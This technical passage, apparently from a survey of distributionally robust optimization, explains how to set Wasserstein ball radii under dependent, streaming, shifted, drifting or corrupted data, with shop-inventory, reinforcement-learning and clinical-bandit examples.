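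For example, a shop may promise to meet all demand on at least 90 per cent of days and have records of demand on 100 past days. The lowest stock that would have kept the promise on the sample is the 90th smallest demand. If demand is continuous, this stock keeps the promise under the true distribution in only 42 per cent of samples. For demand that is uniform between 0 and 100, adding about 6 units raises that share to 95 per cent. A robust constraint can provide this margin. The extra stock costs money in every sample, so it would look like a loss if only average costs were compared.

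### What a fair test would compare

All methods should have the same information for tuning. *Scenario-based Regularization* (2025) reports gains over the sample average approximation across 200 samples of 50 observations, but for each sample it chose the parameter with the lowest true expected cost. Users don't know the true cost, and choosing this way can make a useless method look good. Suppose the only alternative to the plain decision is one shifted by a standard error, which doubles the expected regret. Choosing whichever has the lower true cost in each sample would still cut expected regret by 40 per cent compared with the plain decision. A fair test tunes the radius by cross-validation or the bootstrap on the observed sample, includes zero as a candidate, and judges the result on new data.

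The test should also include ordinary regularization, tuned the same way. In linear regression, a robust problem can be identical to the square-root Lasso, or have the same set of solutions as ridge regression. In those cases, beating unpenalized least squares shows only that a penalty helped. If the ambiguity set leads to an unfamiliar penalty, the comparison should show whether that penalty does better than a standard one. Lam and Wang cite benchmark studies in which robust methods gained little over the sample average approximation.

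The natural comparison for a robust certificate is the lowest sample average plus an offset, such as 1.645 times its estimated standard error. When the best decision is unique and the problem is smooth, this offset gives the same 95 per cent reliability in large samples as the one-sided chi-square certificate. Adding it doesn't change the seller's order, so the seller avoids the doubled regret. When many decisions are nearly tied, both the offset and the robust radius have to be larger. The test should adjust both methods to the same reliability on simulated data, then compare the height of their certificates and the regret of their decisions.

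## What if the data are dependent, corrupted or from a different distribution?

The radii derived so far assume that the observations are independent draws from P and that P also generates the outcomes the decision will face. Both assumptions are used to calculate the radius, but the coverage argument holds without them. The calculation uses independence twice, in the bound on the mean distance and in McDiarmid's inequality.

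### Dependent observations

Suppose a shop's daily demand lies between 0 and 1. Each day's demand repeats the previous day's with probability 0.8 and is otherwise a fresh draw from P. Every day's demand then has the distribution P, but a record of 1,000 days contains only about 200 fresh draws.

The bound on the mean distance uses only the random error in the share of observations that falls in each region. To extend it, Fournier and Guillin measure dependence with coefficients ρ_k. The covariance between any function of one observation and any function of the observation k steps later is at most ρ_k times the product of their standard deviations. For a region with probability p, the variance of the observed share is then at most

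(p(1 − p)/N) · (1 + 2ρ₁ + 2ρ₂ + …).

With independent data, the last bracket is 1. Dependence therefore affects the bound in the same way as a reduction of the sample size from N to

effective sample size = N/(1 + 2ρ₁ + 2ρ₂ + …).

If the ρ_k have a finite sum, the mean distance shrinks at the same rate as for independent data. In the shop's case ρ_k = 0.8^k, so the coefficients sum to 4 and the effective sample size is 1,000/9, or about 111. That size is below 200 because the fresh draws repeat for unequal numbers of days. The one-dimensional bound on the mean distance, 0.5/√N, rises from 0.016 to 0.047.

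Fournier and Guillin bound only the mean for dependent data and leave tail bounds to later work. The user could apply Markov's inequality to the mean, but at β = 0.05 this gives a radius of 0.047/0.05 ≈ 0.95, almost the full range of demand. A better bound requires a limit on how much one observation can influence later ones. Boissard's *Simple bounds for the convergence of empirical and occupation measures* (2011) gives such bounds for contracting Markov chains, where the influence of the present state shrinks by a constant factor at every step.

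The shop's demand is a contracting chain with factor 0.8. Changing one day's demand changes the Wasserstein distance by at most 1/N directly, by 0.8/N on average through the next day, by 0.64/N through the day after, and so on, which adds up to 5/N. The argument behind McDiarmid's inequality still works with this larger influence, but the second part of the radius becomes five times as large, rising from 0.039 to 0.19. The radius for 95 per cent coverage is therefore 0.24, compared with 0.055 for 1,000 independent days.

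Other results cover weaker conditions. Fournier and Guillin also treat Markov chains that do not start in their long-run distribution. Dedecker and Merlevède (2015), in *Behavior of the Wasserstein distance between the empirical and the marginal distributions*, prove moment bounds and a central limit theorem under a weak form of dependence. *Wasserstein Concentration of Empirical Measures for Dependent Data* (2026) assumes only that the sample moments stabilize as the sample grows and that the tails are light enough, with no mixing condition.

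All these balls are meant to contain the long-run distribution. They do not describe the distribution of tomorrow's demand given today's. In the example, tomorrow's demand equals today's with a probability of at least 80 per cent. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Markovian Data* (Li, Sutter and Kuhn, 2021) uses the large-deviation approach to develop an alternative to these balls for data from a Markov chain with finitely many states.

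### Data that arrive over time

A decision-maker who keeps collecting independent data can recompute the radius after each observation. In *Online data assimilation in distributionally robust optimization*, Li and Martínez (2018) attach a certificate and a failure probability β_n to each sample size n. Their algorithm improves the decision between observations and adds each new one when it arrives. The reliability 1 − β_n approaches 1 as data accumulate.

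If each certificate holds with a probability of 95 per cent, a user who waits for a favourable one and then stops has no 95 per cent guarantee. If the failure probabilities β_n add up to 0.05, all the certificates hold together with a probability of at least 95 per cent, so the user may stop at any time. One suitable choice is β_n = 0.05 · 6/(π²n²). For independent demands between 0 and 1, it gives a radius of 0.30 after 100 observations and 0.11 after 1,000, compared with 0.17 and 0.055 for a single certificate at a sample size fixed in advance.

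The optimization problem also grows with every observation. According to *Fast Online Distributionally Robust Optimization via Data Compression* (2025), the shrinking radius does not make up for the extra computation. Compressing the data keeps the problem small but requires a slightly larger radius. If the user divides the range of demand into 20 equal intervals and rounds each demand to the midpoint of its interval, no observation moves by more than 0.025, so adding 0.025 to the radius preserves coverage.

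*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Online Learning* (2026) keeps the radius fixed and updates the centre of the ball as data arrive. Each round requires one worst-case calculation and one small change to the decision. The analysis compares the average of these decisions with the robust optimum for a ball around P, so the safety margin remains however much data arrives. This margin is worth some loss of performance under P if future outcomes may come from a different distribution.

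### A radius in two parts

Suppose P generates the data, but a different distribution T, the target, generates the outcomes. The Wasserstein distance satisfies the triangle inequality, so

W(P_N, T) ≤ W(P_N, P) + W(P, T).

The first term is sampling error, which the earlier radii bound with probability 1 − β. The second is the shift between the two distributions. If the user can bound the shift, a ball whose radius is the sum of the two bounds contains T with probability at least 1 − β. Relative entropy and the chi-square divergence do not satisfy the triangle inequality, so the user cannot add two divergence radii in this way.

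Take a sampling part of 0.12 at N = 1,000 that falls like 1/√N, and an assumed shift of at most 0.05.

| Observations | Sampling part | Shift part | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.038 | 0.05 | 0.088 |
| 100,000 | 0.012 | 0.05 | 0.062 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 0.05 | 0.054 |

At 1,000 observations, more data would still shrink the radius considerably. At a million, only a better limit on the shift would.

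The shift part of the radius has to be set using evidence from outside the sample, such as how much demand changed between earlier years or how much a machine's parts can wear. The samples come from P whether T equals P or every future demand will be 0.05 higher, so no calculation on them can distinguish the two cases. Cross-validation and the bootstrap do not help, because their validation data also come from P.

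The sampling part of the radius can be smaller than a coverage radius. For a loss with steepness L, the expected loss under T exceeds the one under P by at most L · W(P, T). With five demands, 1,000 observations and one convex loss fixed in advance, Gao's radius of 0.039 is enough for the sampling part, and adding 0.05 for the shift gives a total of 0.089. With the general coverage bound, the total would be 0.61 for protecting this loss against the same shift.

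### Guarantees with a radius that does not vanish

Most bounds on the quality of a robust decision assume that T equals P, and they get worse as the radius grows. They therefore cannot show when a larger radius helps. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, instead bound the regret under the target. For bounded data and losses with steepness at most L, and for families of losses of limited complexity, the regret with a type-1 ball of radius r is at most the sum of four terms:

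- L · max(W(P, T) − r, 0), for the part of the shift that the ball does not cover;
- the amount that a ball of radius r around P adds to the expected loss of the best decision under P;
- the lowest expected loss under P minus the lowest under T, which no method can change;
- a statistical error of order 1/√N.

The radius can stay fixed as N grows, because the statistical error is a separate term. As in Gao's bounds, the rate of this error does not depend on the dimension of the data.

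Raising r lowers the first term and raises the second. Once r exceeds the shift, the first term is zero and a larger r only raises the second. Below that point, each unit of radius lowers the first term by L and raises the second by at most L, so the bound improves only if the best decision under P has a loss less steep than L. Even then, the decision that did best on the sample may have an equally flat loss, so a smaller upper bound does not prove that the robust decision is better.

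An example from the paper shows this limitation. The loss is |1 − xz|, the decision x lies between 0 and 1, and every observation of z equals 1. Minimizing the sample average loss gives x = 1, and so does the robust problem at any radius below 1. Robust satisficing, which accepts a set loss on the sample in exchange for less sensitivity, gives x = 0.4 when the accepted loss is 0.6. If z turns out to be 3, its loss is 0.2, compared with 2 for the other two methods. If z stays at 1, its loss is 0.6 and theirs is zero.

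Li, Mao and colleagues then compare how well the two methods use partial information about the shift. When the user knows the size of the shift but not its direction, setting r to that size removes the first term, and the bound favours the robust problem. When the user knows the direction but badly underestimates the size, the bound can favour robust satisficing. A sufficient condition is that the assumed size is at most 1 − k/L times the true size, where k is the sensitivity that robust satisficing achieves. For example, if k is 40 per cent of L and the true shift is 0.05, the condition holds when the assumed shift is 0.03 or less.

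### Gradual drift

If the distribution drifts a little every day, recent observations are more relevant than old ones, but using only recent ones leaves a small sample. Keehan, Anderson and Wiesemann (2025), in *Don't Look Back in Anger*, centre the ball on a weighted sample and choose the weights to balance the error from drift against the error from a small sample. They assume a known limit on the drift since each observation, which depends on the observation's age. With weights w_t that add up to 1, the effective sample size is 1/Σw_t², and the error from drift is at most the weighted average of the drift limits.

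Suppose demand lies between 0 and 1 and its distribution drifts by at most 0.0005 a day. If the shop weights the last n days equally, the radius for 95 per cent coverage is about 1.72/√n + 0.0005(n + 1)/2. This radius is 0.32 for 30 days, 0.17 for 230 days and 0.30 for 1,000 days, so discarding the oldest three-quarters of a 1,000-day record makes the ball much smaller. Triangular weights, which fall linearly to zero with age, do slightly better, giving a radius of 0.165 when spread over about 330 days. Keehan and colleagues found that triangular weights outperformed both a fixed window and simple exponential smoothing across a wide range of settings.

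In practice, they suggest choosing the drift limits by how well past decisions would have performed, which assumes that future drift will resemble past drift.

### Corrupted records

A few wrong records can badly distort a Wasserstein ball. Suppose 99 of 100 demands are recorded correctly, lie between 8 and 12 and average 10, but a clerk has typed the last one, also 10, as 1,000. Correcting it moves 1 per cent of the mass by 990, so the recorded sample is 9.9 away from the correct one. A ball around the recorded sample would need a radius of about that size to contain the true distribution.

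*Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2023) uses a set that allows for both small movements of any of the data and arbitrary corruption of a limited share α. In the simplest version, a distribution belongs to the set if it is within distance ε of what remains after discarding a share α of the sample and rescaling the rest. If the bad records make up at most that share and the good ones are within ε of P, discarding the bad ones shows that P belongs to the set.

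This condition is not enough, because the opponent could discard a good record and keep the 1,000. The set therefore also limits how widely a distribution may spread around a robust estimate of its centre, such as the median. Suppose the root mean square distance from 10 may be at most σ = 2. A distribution that gives 1,000 a probability of 1/99 has a root mean square distance of about 99, so the set excludes it. For any distribution in the set, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that a share α of the probability can move the mean by at most σ√α, or 0.2 for α = 1 per cent. This bound does not shrink as N grows if the share of bad records stays the same. Like the limit on a shift, α and σ are assumptions that the user has to justify.

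### Several imperfect sources

A decision-maker may have a few observations from the target distribution and many from similar ones. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2024) draws a ball around the empirical distribution of each data source and optimizes over the distributions that lie in all the balls. Each radius has one part for sampling error and one for the shift between that source and the target.

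For example, a new shop has 100 days of demand records and a neighbouring shop has 10,000. Demand lies between 0 and 1, and the owner assumes that the two shops' demand distributions are at most 0.05 apart. With a failure probability of 2.5 per cent for each ball, the radius is 0.19 around the new shop's sample and 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07 around the neighbour's. The new shop's distribution lies in both balls with a probability of at least 95 per cent, and their intersection is no larger than the smaller ball.

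Comparing the two samples can also show that the assumed shift is too small. If they are more than about 0.25 apart, the balls do not overlap, which happens at most 5 per cent of the time if the assumption is right. But the owner gains nothing by replacing the assumed shift with the observed distance between the samples. To allow for sampling error in the shop's own records, the neighbour's ball would then need a radius of that distance plus 0.19. By the triangle inequality, it would contain the whole of the shop's own ball, so the intersection would just be the shop's own ball. The neighbour's data help only if the owner knows something more about the shift. The paper expresses such knowledge as a prior distribution and, if there are target data, updates it using the observed distance between the samples.

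Optimizing over an intersection is NP-hard in general, but Keehan and colleagues note that it takes only polynomial time when either the number of sources or the dimension is fixed. They also explain that the approach does not suit drifting data, where each day is a separate source with a single observation, because a ball around one observation needs a large radius that does not shrink as more days arrive. Even if demand never changes and every observation is identical, the intersection does not shrink to the true distribution.

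### Reinforcement learning and contextual bandits

In robust reinforcement learning, the distribution shift often comes from training in a simulator whose friction or sensor noise differs from the real system's. Xu, Panaganti and Kalathil (2023), in *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, draw the same number of next states from the simulator for every state, action and time step. They estimate each transition probability as the fraction of draws that reach that next state, then put a ball around each estimated distribution. The user fixes the radius in advance to reflect the gap between simulator and reality, and reduces sampling error by drawing more samples rather than enlarging the ball.

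For balls in total variation distance, the learned policy's worst-case total reward is within g of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − β, if the total number of simulated transitions is at least

(8H⁵K/g²) · ln(32H³K/(gβ)),

where H is the number of steps and K the number of state–action pairs. The radius does not appear in this formula. With ten steps, 100 pairs, rewards of at most 1 per step, g = 1 and β = 0.05, the formula requires about 1.4 billion transitions.

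A contextual bandit is a simpler problem with no sequence of states. A system observes a context, such as a patient's age group, chooses an action, such as a treatment, and sees only that action's reward. In *Minimax Optimality for Factored Optimal-Transport Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, Luong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) learn a policy from past records when both the mix of patients and the effects of treatment may change. They use one ball for the distribution of contexts and another for the rewards for each combination of context and action. Both radii are fixed allowances for a shift.

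Suppose a treatment succeeds half the time, each success is worth 1, and the budget for squared distance is 0.04. The opponent lowers the value of every success from 1 to 0.72, which uses 0.5 × 0.28² ≈ 0.04 of the budget. The robust reward is therefore 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.36. More records make the estimate of this number more precise but do not raise it towards 0.5.

A separate penalty covers the estimation error. In a cell with m records, it is

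D · (√(π/(2m)) + √(ln(2K/β)/(2m))),

where D is the largest possible reward, K is now the number of cells, and the penalty never exceeds D. The first term bounds the mean error, and the second makes the bound hold in all cells at once with probability at least 1 − β/2. With D = 1, 24 cells and β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.30 for 100 records and 0.03 for 10,000. A treatment with an estimated robust reward of 0.75 from 100 records therefore scores 0.45 and loses to one with 0.60 from 10,000 records, which scores 0.57. This guards against the optimizer's curse, since a treatment with few records is more likely to look good by chance.

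Luong and colleagues tested this penalty on 58 reward distributions and 20 sample sizes from 10 to a million, with 1,000 replications of each combination. The error did not exceed the penalty in any of the 1.16 million runs, and the penalty was always at least 2.79 times the 95th percentile of the error. For a fair coin and a million records, the penalty equals almost six standard errors, which a normal variable exceeds about once in 100 million draws. The lack of failures is therefore unsurprising, and the test mainly shows how conservative the constants are. The test took the size of the two balls as given, so it did not assess that choice.

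When Luong and colleagues applied the method to recommendation records from a fashion retailer, they used validation data to choose a factor that scaled the penalty down, because the theoretical penalty was very conservative. The proven guarantee no longer holds when this factor is below 1.

Their other application was a trial of aspirin and heparin in 19,435 stroke patients, with four countries held back for testing. They based the radius for contexts on how much the mix of patients differed among the training countries, and chose the multiplier by holding out groups of those countries in turn. A sample from a single country could not have provided this evidence about the shift. In the test countries, they estimated that the robust policy would leave 43.4 per cent of patients alive and independent after six months, compared with 36.3 per cent for the same method with both radii set to zero.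 The 90 per cent interval for the difference runs from 1.2 to 11.5 percentage points.
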